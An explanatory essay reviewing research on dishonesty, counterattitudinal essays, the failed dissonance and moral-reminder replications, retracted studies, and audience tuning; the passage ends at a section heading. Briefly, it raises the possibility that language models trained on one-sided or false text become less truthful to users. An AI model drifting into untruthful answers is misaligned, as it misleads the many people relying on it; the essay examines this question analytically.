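# Does practiced deception or arguing against one's own view make people less honest? The human evidence and what it suggests about language models

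## What could change in a person who says what they do not believe

A student who opposes a rise in tuition fees writes an essay in favour of one because her instructor assigned it. Psychologists call this counterattitudinal advocacy, or arguing for a position one rejects, and since the 1950s they have run experiments on how it affects the person arguing. Debaters, trial lawyers, actors and liars also say things they do not believe, and researchers have separately studied lying and cheating for money. Both lines of research bear on the old worry that people who practise saying false or one-sided things become less honest.

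Writing the essay could change the student in at least five ways. Her belief about tuition fees could move toward the side she argued. She could remember the figures that helped her case and forget the others. She could become more skilled at lying, so that putting together a convincing false story takes less effort. She could become more willing to lie when lying would benefit her. And she could see herself differently, perhaps as less honest than she had thought.

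Honesty is the disposition to make sincere assertions that match one's beliefs, so an honest person can be mistaken. If the student finds her own arguments persuasive and tells a friend a week later that fees should rise, she isn't lying. She said the opposite a month ago, but she has changed her mind. Similarly, a man might play up a colleague's generosity to a listener who likes the colleague, and later remember the colleague as more generous than he was. If he then writes a reference letter from that memory, the letter is inaccurate, but he isn't lying, because he believes what it says.

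Only a greater willingness to lie is in itself a loss of honesty. A person can become better at lying and still seldom lie. A changed view of oneself matters mainly if it makes a person more willing to lie, as some psychologists think it does. This distinction is easy to miss because essay experiments usually measure only attitudes. A replication of the standard design in 39 laboratories, for instance, asked students afterwards what they thought of the policy they had written about, but did not test whether they would lie.

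### Who knows and who gains

A sincere assertion is a statement the speaker presents as their own belief. An assertion is performative when the speaker and audience both understand that it is not the speaker's own claim. For example, an actor who says on stage that he has killed the king deceives nobody. To distinguish between cases, it helps to ask whether the audience knows the speaker is not stating their own belief, and who gains from the statement.

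| Kind of speech | Does the audience know? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned essay | Yes, if readers know of the assignment; no, if they take it for the student's own view | The student may earn a grade or course credit |
| Debate speech | Yes | The speaker's team, if it wins |
| Stage role | Yes | The company and its audience |
| Lie told on instruction | The person who gave the instruction knows; the target usually does not | Often nobody, or the person who gave the instruction |
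| Self-serving lie | No | The liar |

The essay is hard to classify because the same text can be a classroom exercise or a deception, depending on what its readers have heard about it. A lie told on instruction may well mislead its target, but it reveals little about whether the speaker would lie unprompted, because somebody else chose it. Researchers can use instructed lies to study skill and memory, but evidence on willingness to lie has to come from situations in which people are free to choose whether to lie and stand to gain from lying.

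### How researchers measure honesty

The usual method is to give people information that nobody else has, pay them according to what they report, and let them choose whether to report it truthfully. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 558 such experiments from 130 articles. Participants were anonymous in all of them, and nobody was punished for lying.

In a sender-receiver game, one participant (the sender) sees how much two options would pay each player, then tells the other (the receiver) which option is better for the receiver. The receiver chooses without seeing the payoffs, and what one player gains the other typically loses. A sender can therefore earn more by sending a false message, and the researcher can see who did. On average, 51% of messages were false. Even this measure of honesty is imperfect, because some senders tell the truth expecting the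 receiver not to believe it.

In the matrix task, participants search each matrix of twelve numbers, such as 4.56, for the two that add up to exactly 10.00. When time runs out, they count their own successes and collect, say, a dollar for each. To detect overclaiming, researchers either compare the claims with the scores of a control group whose answers they check, or match each claim to the worksheet through a hidden code. Among participants for whom Gerlach and colleagues had individual data, 48% claimed too much, though mostly not by much. Across all the matrix experiments, people claimed about 17% of the matrices they had not solved. Some of this overclaiming is presumably miscounting.

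Die-roll tasks are simpler and more private. Suppose 600 people each roll a die unobserved and receive a dollar for every point they report. If all of them are truthful, about 100 will report each number and the average claim will be $3.50. Now suppose the average claim is $4.24, as in the pooled die-roll experiments, and only 48 people, or 8%, report a one. The group has collected $444 too much. About 100 people will have rolled a one, and nobody gains by reporting a one falsely, so roughly 52 of those 100 reported something higher. The researcher can be confident that dozens of people lied but can't identify them, because about 100 people did roll a six and any given person who reports one may well be among them. The lying rate for the whole group is at most 52%, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying.

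Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran into this limit. Their participants rolled a twelve-sided die twice, which gives an average total of 13 if everyone reports honestly. The two groups reported averages of 14.76 and 14.48, so people in both had cheated, but the researchers could not tell which ones. For their next four studies they switched to word puzzles, some of them unsolvable, so that they could identify anyone who claimed to have solved more than was possible.

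Experiments like these compare groups, and researchers often express the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when d is 0.8, compared with 50% when the groups do not differ. The sign of d shows only which group scored higher, and it depends on which average the researchers chose to subtract from the other.

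### How reliable the published results are

In a well-known 2008 study, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves. They asked some participants to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books from high school, then gave both groups the matrix task with a chance to cheat. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer matrices on average. Individual claims had a standard deviation of about 3, so d was 0.48.

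*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment ten years later in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people, under a protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than the control group (d = −0.04), a difference in the opposite direction to the original. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer matrices to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction anywhere near 1.45. Published findings can evidently be consistent and still be wrong, since Gerlach and colleagues described those on moral reminders as consistent across tasks after searching the literature in January 2018, before this result came out.

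A second prominent result also failed to replicate. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Their first experiment had 101 participants, about 30 in each condition, and a d of −1.05, where a negative d means less cheating. Groups that small are a reason for caution, because an experiment needs close to 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2. When Kristal and colleagues, who included all five of the original authors, repeated the experiment with 1,235 people, d was −0.04. They also posted the data from the 2012 paper. Other researchers then found anomalies in those data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*.

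A third case directly concerns the student and her essay. *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (Gino, Kouchaki and Galinsky, 2015) described a study in which 491 Harvard students wrote about a campus issue, arguing for or against their own side. Those who argued against their own side rated cleansing products as more desirable (4.26 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers took this as a sign that arguing against oneself makes a person feel impure. The result would have been rare direct evidence that writing such an essay changes how people see themselves.

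The data do not support it. *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post by three behavioural scientists on their blog Data Colada, reported that 20 students had answered "Harvard" when asked for their year in school. All 20 answers were within 35 rows of the data file, and every one of these students who had argued against their own view had given the cleansing products the highest possible rating. Harvard had hired a forensic firm to compare the published file with the original survey files. The firm's findings became public as court exhibits, which the bloggers summarised in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023). In the original data the effect was far from statistically significant (the p-values were above 0.86, and the usual threshold is below 0.05), and the firm could not trace 25 of the published rows to any survey. *Psychological Science* retracted this paper and another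 by Francesca Gino in July 2023 at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023).

Gino denies misconduct. She had already sued Harvard when it revoked her tenure in 2025. In early November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider one claim. At that point the court had entered no final judgment, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her was still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). None of this changes the retraction of the essay study. The bloggers wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data.

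Ordinary selective publication may well have distorted the field more than fraud has. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 test results from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had pooled. About two thirds were statistically significant. Bartoš estimated, from how the significant results bunched just past the threshold, that an exact repeat of such a study would succeed about 38% of the time, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results agreed with one another more closely than chance should allow. Bartoš coded the articles alone, and all of them predate 2019. The estimate applies to the body of work as a whole, not to any particular paper.

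The pooled figures also have problems. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks, where people report a private coin toss for a prize. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) checked a few of the underlying studies. In one, German students could choose a game that paid two euros and allowed no cheating, or a private game that paid one euro and allowed it. The meta-analysis recorded 100% liars because it counted only the 47% of students who chose the private game, nearly all of whom cheated. In another, 60 students tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for each tails they reported. About four of them should have tossed no tails, but nobody reported that, so the meta-analysis again recorded 100% liars, an estimate based on about four people.

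Gerlach and colleagues replied that they should have left out the study with the two games, and that they had miscoded two conditions of another. Their corrected estimates were 50% and 30%, so the gap remained. The harder criticism to answer is that such averages depend on whom researchers tested and what they offered. One paper, which offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate as the reward, was counted 48 times in the coin-flip average. Counting it once would raise that average from 30% to 35%.

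So no laboratory figure for "the share of people who lie" deserves much weight. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, provided the groups are large and people are assigned to them at random. The cleanest test of the worry about the student would randomly assign people to argue for or against their own view, then give both groups the same die-rolling test of honesty.

People now ask the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Users ask them for one-sided essays, villains' speeches and deliberate falsehoods, and developers sometimes train them further on such text. If this made a model less truthful when answering plain questions, a very large number of people would get worse answers.

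## Writing an essay against one's own view

In experiments on essays like the student's, researchers usually finish by asking writers what they now think about the issue. The results show how far one short essay shifts a belief, and they give some evidence about why. The reason matters for honesty, because a student who is convinced by her own arguments is different from one who adjusts her opinion to excuse what she did.

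### From a paid lie to a free choice

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King asked students to give short talks from a prepared outline while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further toward the talk's conclusion than the listeners' did. Both groups were exposed to much the same arguments, so putting the case into words oneself seemed to make it more persuasive.

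In 1957, Leon Festinger gave a different explanation for such changes. He proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to relieve it, often by changing an attitude. A student who has just argued for higher fees can't take the essay back, so she might decide that higher fees would not be so bad.

The experiment that made this idea famous used a lie instead of an essay. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They offered some of the men $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told her nothing. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the men to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in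 the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, with 20 men in each group.

*Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, explains that the result surprised psychologists who thought bigger rewards change people more. Festinger thought that $20 is a good reason to lie, so a man paid that much has little need to justify the lie to himself. A man paid $1 doesn't have that excuse, but if he comes to think the tasks were fairly enjoyable, he no longer has to believe he lied for almost nothing.

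Researchers later began to vary how free people felt to refuse, as well as how much they were paid. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones paid students 50 cents or $2.50 to write an essay supporting a ban on certain campus speakers. Among students who felt free to refuse, those who were paid less moved further toward supporting the ban, as Festinger would have expected. Among students who had no choice, those who were paid more moved further. Dissonance seemed to require choice, and for decades researchers assumed that it did.

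The resulting procedure is called induced compliance. In a typical session, a student learns that her university is considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wants arguments on both sides. It already has enough arguments against, so she should write only in favour, whatever she thinks. In the low-choice group, the experimenter tells her to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminds her that taking part is voluntary, waits for her to agree aloud, and gives her a form to sign. She writes for a few minutes and then rates her agreement with the fee rise. If dissonance depends on choice, students in the high-choice group should end up more favourable to the rise than those in the low-choice group, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them write the essay.

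Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a careful version in 1983 with 30 students who had opposed a campus alcohol ban in a survey one to three weeks earlier. Ten argued for the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, ten were instructed to argue for it, and ten freely argued against it. Those who freely argued for the ban moved further toward it than the others, with a d of 2.40. With an effect that large, a random student from that group would move further toward the ban than a random student from the others about 95% of the time. Few real effects in psychology are so large, and estimates of the typical effect in social psychology are 0.30 and 0.43. With only ten students in each group, the confidence interval was also wide, from 1.40 to 3.37.

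### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Self-perception is another possible reason, besides dissonance, why writers come to agree with their essays. In the 1960s Daryl Bem argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an outside observer would, from what they have done and under what conditions. An observer who sees someone freely write in favour of higher fees will conclude that she probably has some sympathy for them. If someone ordered her to write it, or paid her well, the observer learns little about her attitude. Bem's account therefore makes the same predictions about pay and choice as Festinger's, without assuming any discomfort.

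Self-persuasion is an even simpler explanation. To write in favour of higher fees, the student has to think of reasons for them, and some may strike her as good. She might recall that the library closes early for lack of staff, which she had never connected with fees. On this account, it makes no difference whether she was free to refuse, since the reasons are equally good either way. The change in her view should depend on how convincing she finds her arguments, and perhaps on how easily they came to mind.

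Dissonance theorists also disagree about what produces dissonance. Many hold that people must feel responsible for what they did, which requires choice. Others have gone back to Festinger's original claim that inconsistency is enough.

| Explanation | What changes the attitude | Does free choice add to the change? | Does discomfort drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance, if choice is essential | The wish to end the discomfort of having freely acted against one's view | Yes | Yes |
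| Dissonance, if inconsistency is enough | The wish to end the discomfort of having acted against one's view | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Self-perception | An inference from one's own behaviour | Yes | No |
| Self-persuasion | The arguments one has thought of | No | No |

The usual comparison of high-choice and low-choice essays can't separate all of these. Students in both groups write the same kind of essay, so if writing it changes minds, both groups will move and the comparison won't show the effect. Many researchers also measured attitudes only once, after the essay. A gap between groups could then arise because students who had no choice resented it and turned further against the policy. To rule that out, researchers need to measure attitudes before the essay too and include a third group that writes about something else.

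### The experiment in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, built both into a much larger version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Outside experts approved the design and main analyses before data collection. In most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which had drawn the most uniform opposition of the 15 policies the team tested. Two laboratories used harder exams or 6 a.m. classes instead.

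At 37 of the laboratories, students first gave their opinion in an online survey, on average a little over two weeks before the session. The session began with an unrelated task, after which the computer randomly assigned students to one of three groups. The first group were asked to argue for the fee rise and reminded that they could refuse. The second were simply told to argue for it. The third were asked to suggest other topics for a future committee to look into, with the same reminder that they could refuse. This neutral essay replaced the one in which Croyle and Cooper's students had defended their own view. Defending a view can strengthen it, which would have made the effect of arguing against it look larger than it was.

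Students had three to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. They then immediately rated their agreement that their university should raise its fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The experimenters necessarily knew who had received the reminder, but among those students they did not know who was arguing for the fee rise and who was writing the neutral essay. The experimenters' expectations are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between those two groups.

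The team excluded 902 people because they would not be at the same university the next year, and so had little stake in its fees, or because they had guessed the study's purpose. It excluded 112 because something had disturbed their session, and some people were in both groups. It also excluded a laboratory in Oman, where 40 of 76 students refused to write the essay. That left 3,822 students for the comparison of final opinions and 2,724 for the comparison of change, more than the 1,760 the team had calculated it needed to detect small effects.

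The reminder made students who argued for the fee rise feel freer to decline the essay. They rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9 on average with the reminder and 4.44 without it. But their support for the rise increased by almost the same amount from the earlier survey, 1.00 points with the reminder and 0.97 without it (d = 0.02). The 95% confidence interval for d ran from −0.07 to 0.11, so any true effect of the reminder on opinions is very small.

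The essay itself did make a difference. Students who wrote the neutral essay moved by only 0.47 points, less than those who had freely argued for the fee rise (d = 0.31, confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41).

The essay had a modest effect of about half a point. The average rose by 1.00 point among students who argued freely and by 0.47 in the neutral group, who had not argued for higher fees, a difference of 0.53. Random variation between the two measurements could explain some of the neutral group's rise, because students had started at about 1.6 on a scale whose lowest value is 1, which left much more room for answers to rise than to fall. Hearing that a committee was seriously considering the fee rise may also have made it seem more reasonable.

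After the essay, students who had freely argued for the fee rise averaged 2.60, and students who had written the neutral essay averaged 2.14, on a scale where 5 means neither agree nor disagree. Arguing for the rise therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between the neutral group's average and the midpoint (0.46 of 2.86 points), and the typical student who did so still firmly opposed the policy. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had argued for the rise would have moved further toward supporting it about 59% of the time.

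Individual changes varied more among students who had argued for the fee rise (a standard deviation of 1.81) than in the neutral group (1.49). This suggests that the average change of half a point came from some students moving several points while many barely moved, rather than from everyone softening slightly.

The findings held under other analyses. About 11% of students who could refuse, and 6% of those who were simply told to write, either wrote no essay or did not stick to arguments for the fee rise. Earlier researchers usually dropped such students. That can create a false effect, because these students probably have the strongest opinions, and dropping more of them from one group makes that group look more persuadable. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, then repeated it without them. The effect of choice on attitude change rose only to 0.05, still not significant,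 and the effect of the essay was 0.33. Averaging four questions about fees instead of using one gave the same pattern, and the results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

### Why discomfort does not explain the change

Because choice made no difference, the results count against Bem's account and against the version of dissonance theory in which choice is essential. They are still consistent with self-persuasion and with the view that inconsistency alone is enough to change attitudes. Sleegers, one of the two lead authors, favoured a dissonance reading in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, where he said that the change after the essay tended to support the theory's core idea.

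Arguing against one's own view evidently feels somewhat unpleasant, whether or not the writer chose to do it. Students who had freely argued for the fee rise rated their discomfort while writing at 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.87 for those who wrote the neutral essay. They also felt more conflicted, at 2.61 compared with 1.89. Students who were told to argue for the rise gave nearly the same ratings as those who chose to.

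Dissonance explains the change, though, only if the discomfort produced it, which researchers check with a mediation analysis. If the essay made students uncomfortable and the discomfort made them more favourable to the fee rise, then comparing essay writers with equally uncomfortable neutral writers should remove much of the difference in opinion. Instead, the gap in final opinion grew from 0.46 points before adjustment to 0.51 points after adjusting for discomfort, and to 0.63 points after adjusting for feeling conflicted.

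The reason is that, among students who had freely argued for the fee rise, opinions of it were about 0.28 points less favourable for each extra point of discomfort. The neutral group showed no clear relationship. The obvious interpretation is that the students who most strongly opposed higher fees found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade.

A defender of dissonance theory can answer that changing one's attitude is supposed to relieve the discomfort. Students rated the policy before their feelings, so those who had already changed their minds might have felt better by the time they answered. The question asked how they had felt while writing, but people's current mood can affect how they remember a feeling. Vaidis and colleagues note that dissonance theorists disagree about whether discomfort should go with more attitude change or less. The result is therefore inconclusive,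 but the discomfort ratings also give the theory little support, because it could fit either relationship.

The team also used the discomfort as an argument against Bem's self-perception theory, which involves no unpleasant feelings. This doesn't seem to follow, because a student can dislike writing an essay and still infer her attitude from having written it. The stronger evidence against Bem is that an essay written on instruction changed opinions as much as one written freely.

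Self-persuasion accounts for the main results with the fewest assumptions. Students who argued for higher fees thought of reasons for them, and it did not matter whether they had been free to refuse. Discomfort could then be a side effect of the task. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group read arguments for the fee rise without writing any. The data may allow a partial test. Three raters scored the persuasiveness of each student's arguments from 1 to 4, but the published analysis did not use these scores. If students who wrote more persuasive arguments shifted further towards supporting the rise, after allowing for their initial views, that would favour self-persuasion.

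### Did the students without a choice feel free anyway?

The best-known objection came from the dissonance researchers Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones. Students who were told to write the essay rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. If so, both groups in the experiment had a choice, and we would expect both to change. The same argument would save Bem's account, since an essay that someone felt half free to decline is still some evidence of what they believe.

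Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected 61 earlier experiments that had reported how free their participants felt. Participants in the replication's low-choice group did rate their freedom higher than usual. But in nine of the earlier experiments, the low-choice group's ratings were even higher, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. So researchers had found the effect before even when the low-choice group felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues weaken this reply by also arguing that the earlier literature may be full of false positives. If it is, those nine results can't show that the method works under these conditions.

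The size of the effects gives a better reply. The reminder raised the feeling of freedom by about two points out of nine. At the top of the confidence interval, its effect on opinions was 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points. If opinions rise steadily with felt freedom, each point of freedom adds at most about 0.1 points of agreement, and probably much less. The objection holds only if there is a threshold, so that people below, say, 3 on the scale feel no dissonance and people above it feel it in full. Some theorists have proposed an all-or-nothing relationship like this and others a gradual one, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on which is right.

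Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data using each student's own rating of freedom instead of whether the student had received the reminder. Among students who had argued for the fee rise, only those who felt relatively free brought their opinions into line with the essay. The researchers took this to suggest that choice does matter, as long as people perceive it. They also suggested that the method is outdated. Consent forms now stress that taking part is voluntary, and people routinely click to accept cookies on websites, so leaving out the reminder may no longer make anyone feel compelled.

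Students' ratings of their freedom were not experimentally assigned, so other factors may explain the link between those ratings and opinion change. A student who detests the fee rise may resist her own arguments and also feel pushed into writing them. Someone who generally feels in control of life may report more freedom and also feel freer to change an opinion. Students also rated their freedom after rating the policy, so those who had come to agree with their essay may have looked back on it as more voluntary. Sleegers and colleagues raised the first two possibilities. They added that students in the neutral group who reported more freedom had less favourable opinions, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

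The randomly assigned reminder raised students' feeling of freedom by two points but did not move their opinions. If feeling free made students more likely to adopt the view they had argued for, their opinions should have shifted. The two ratings are correlated, but some third factor probably accounts for most of the correlation.

The Harmon-Joneses returned to the dispute in March 2026, after an article in The New Yorker had questioned whether dissonance exists. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a republished magazine column, they stressed that the replication had confirmed one of its two predictions, since students did change their minds after writing. They cited a second reanalysis, by David Lishner, that also linked felt freedom to attitude change, and an experiment that found a similar effect of choice in the language model GPT-4o. They also questioned the choice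 to replicate Croyle and Cooper's paper, because only one of its two experiments had shown the attitude change. That criticism is fair, but it is awkward for defenders of the effect because it means the paper was weaker support for the method than its reputation suggested.

They also hinted that researchers who expect a replication to fail can unintentionally cause it to. Nothing rules this out entirely, but several of the laboratories had found the classic effect in earlier work. The same experimenters, following the same script, also did find an effect of writing the essay, so careless or hostile experimenters would have had to spoil one comparison while leaving the other intact.

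Another objection was that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, with its masks and distancing, and so felt no need to resolve it by changing their minds. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this should also have eliminated the essay's effect, which it did not. Their reply assumes that dissonance caused that effect. If self-persuasion caused it, the effect would have remained even if students blamed the pandemic for their discomfort.

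Sleegers and colleagues had a stronger reply to the Harmon-Joneses' suggestion that the opening task might have made the conflict seem less important. They pointed out that people are almost always in the middle of something, so an effect that a few minutes of unrelated activity can remove would rarely occur outside a laboratory.

### Why earlier studies found larger effects

Before the replication, two meta-analyses had suggested that induced compliance has a substantial effect. Kenworthy and colleagues estimated a d of 0.81 in 2011, the largest of the dissonance methods they compared. Kim and colleagues' 2014 estimate was 0.51 when converted to d. These figures pool experiments with different comparison groups, so neither is exactly comparable to the replication's 0.02 for choice or 0.31 for the essay, but both are well above any effect the replication found.

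The small samples in the earlier experiments probably explain much of the difference. Sleegers and colleagues tabulated 104 studies that had used an essay and varied how much choice people had about writing it, dating back to Linder, Cooper and Jones in 1967. Apart from their own, the average study had about 17 people per condition, half had 13.5 or fewer, and the largest had 70. An experiment with two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and none of the earlier studies had that many. None had a plan registered in advance, and only two had made their data public.

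Small groups make experiments more likely to miss real effects, and they also inflate the effects that get published. With 14 people in each of two groups, the difference has to reach a d of nearly 0.8 before a standard test counts it as statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and journals mostly print significant results. Most published studies will then report effects of about 0.8 or more, while studies that found effects near 0.3 will mostly go unpublished. A meta-analysis of the published studies will therefore overstate the effect. Many of the experiments had more complicated designs, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but Kenworthy's 0.81 is about what one would expect from such a process. Bartoš found signs of the same problem in research on cheating.

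Selective publication could also have made choice appear to matter even if it had no real effect. A hundred small published experiments can look consistent if the failed ones never appear, and researchers who had learned that choice was essential could easily explain a failure by saying that participants hadn't felt they had a choice.

Harmon-Jones and four colleagues have since argued, in a 2025 article on methods, that a replication is only as good as its procedures. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, a critical response on the blog Replication Index, questions whether the original experiments would meet that standard. It points out that psychologists still publish far more positive results than studies of their size could plausibly produce. Methodologists on that side think small groups are a more pressing problem in induced-compliance research than poor procedures, and the numbers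 above support them.

One team has registered a plan, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, to test whether the effects in the data from the 39 laboratories are stronger in more individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as more independent of others. The team has not yet reported results.

### What happened after the students left

Nobody knows how long the half-point effect lasted. Vaidis and colleagues asked for opinions only once, right after students finished the essay, and they note that most dissonance experiments have measured attitudes without any delay. Experimenters also explained the real purpose of the study before students went home, which would have complicated a later measurement. A student who had thought of a good new argument for higher fees might keep it for years, while one who had only spent five minutes thinking about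 one side of the question might return to her old opinion by evening.

Some students may also have changed their answers without changing their minds. A student who has just handed in three paragraphs in favour of higher fees may feel foolish rating the idea at 1, and put down a 3 so as not to contradict herself. The experiment can't distinguish her slightly untrue answer from the honest answer of a student whose opinion softened.

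The essays were hardly lies, because the instructions asked for arguments on one side "whatever one's personal opinion", and the committee that was supposedly going to read them had requested them on those terms. They were closer to debate speeches. Festinger and Carlsmith's men, by contrast, told a stranger something false that she was meant to believe. But the researchers were interested in how much the men said they had enjoyed the tasks, and did not test whether they went on to deceive anyone else. They dropped two men from the analysis for telling the woman that the tasks were really boring.

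In the large replication, students answered questions about the policy, their freedom to refuse, their feelings and how they saw themselves in relation to other people. None of these questions gave them a chance to gain by lying. Having them roll a die in private and report the result for a small payment would have taken another minute. With more than 1,000 students in each group, this test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reported rolls as small as d = 0.11.

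## Adjusting a description to please the listener

The students who wrote in favour of higher fees knew which side the researchers wanted. In ordinary conversation, people often slant a description to fit what they know the listener thinks, without being told to. Psychologists call this audience tuning. An office manager who hears that her boss likes a new employee may describe the employee's long silences in meetings as thoughtful, but she might call them sullen if the boss disliked him. She may feel that she is only being tactful, but experiments suggest she could later remember the employee much as she described him.

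### An ambiguous man and an imaginary listener

E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes introduced the standard procedure in 1978. A student reads a short sketch of a man whose behaviour can be read kindly or unkindly. For example, he rarely changes his mind, even when it might be better if he did, so he could be persistent or stubborn. He sees few people outside work and feels no need to rely on anyone, so he could be independent or aloof. The student must describe him, without giving his name, to a listener who knows him and will try to pick him out from a group. The experimenter mentions in passing that the listener likes or dislikes the man. In most of these experiments the listener does not exist. Later, the student tries to write out the original sketch as exactly as possible.

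In an experiment by Higgins and Rholes, students read a sketch of a man and then described him in writing to a listener. They described him more favourably when the listener liked him. Their memory of the sketch was then biased in the same direction, even when they first tried to recall it two weeks later, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe the experiment's control group in *Shared Reality* (2009). People in this group learned the listener's opinion, read the sketch and expected to write a description, but never wrote one. Their memories showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to produce it.

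A student who calls the man persistent to one listener but would have called him stubborn to another isn't clearly lying, because the sketch supports both words. The experiments did not test whether the speakers became more willing to lie.

The name "saying-is-believing" can cause confusion because other researchers use it for exercises in which people advocate a message so that they will come to adopt it. Lee, Eccles and colleagues (2021), for instance, looked at how far students endorsed the message in videos they had made about their experience of engineering. Such exercises are closer to self-persuasion by essay, since the speaker isn't trying to match a listener's opinion. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) now call the effect discussed in this section "sharing-is-believing", which reflects their explanation of it.

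### When the listener fails to recognise the man

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) tested whether writing a slanted description is enough to bias memory. In the first experiment, 65 students at the University of Cologne described "Michael" to "Armin". Ten minutes after they finished, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had identified Michael from the description, and told the others he had not. All the students then tried to recall the original sketch. Two coders, who did not know what each student had been told, rated the descriptions and the recalled texts from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

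The descriptions averaged +1.00 for a listener who liked Michael and −0.86 for one who disliked him. Among students who heard that Armin had succeeded, recall showed the same pattern, averaging +0.84 and −0.63. The researchers reported this gap as d = 1.23, though their published averages and standard deviations give about 1.5. Among students who heard that Armin had failed, recall averaged +0.16 and 0.00, almost no difference. The larger gap is only about a point and a half on the coders' scale, but d is large because recall varied little within each group.

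Students had already written their descriptions when the news came, so both groups had practised the same kind of slanted wording. They differed only in whether they had reason to go on believing it.

In a second experiment, with 66 students, Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee at a hairdressing school. Students slanted their descriptions for both. After they wrote to a fellow student, their recall of the sketch averaged +0.91 if he liked Michael and −0.82 if he did not (a reported d of 1.21). After they wrote to the hairdressing trainee, the averages were +0.75 and +0.29, and the difference was not statistically significant. Students also rated how trustworthy Armin's judgment of other people was. They trusted the fellow student somewhat more, and those who trusted Armin more had more biased memories.

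The third experiment combined both variations, with 127 students.

| Listener | News about the listener | Recall if he liked Michael | Recall if he disliked Michael | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | Identified Michael | +1.22 | −0.72 | 1.40 |
| Fellow student | Failed to identify him | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Trainee hairdresser | Identified Michael | +0.28 | −0.57 | 0.62 |
| Trainee hairdresser | Failed to identify him | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.02 |

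News of failure clearly reduced the bias in both experiments that used it. The evidence about hairdressers is weaker. Echterhoff and his co-authors wrote that the third experiment replicated this finding too, because the bias was significant with fellow students and not with hairdressers. But when they compared the two directly, the difference was not significant. With about 16 students in each group, a d of 1.40 and a d of 0.62 can easily differ by chance.

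The groups are also too small to show that failure removes the bias altogether. The combined data from the three sets of students who heard that Armin had failed are still consistent with a remaining bias of up to about d = 0.5.

### Slanting a description for money, for laughs or on instruction

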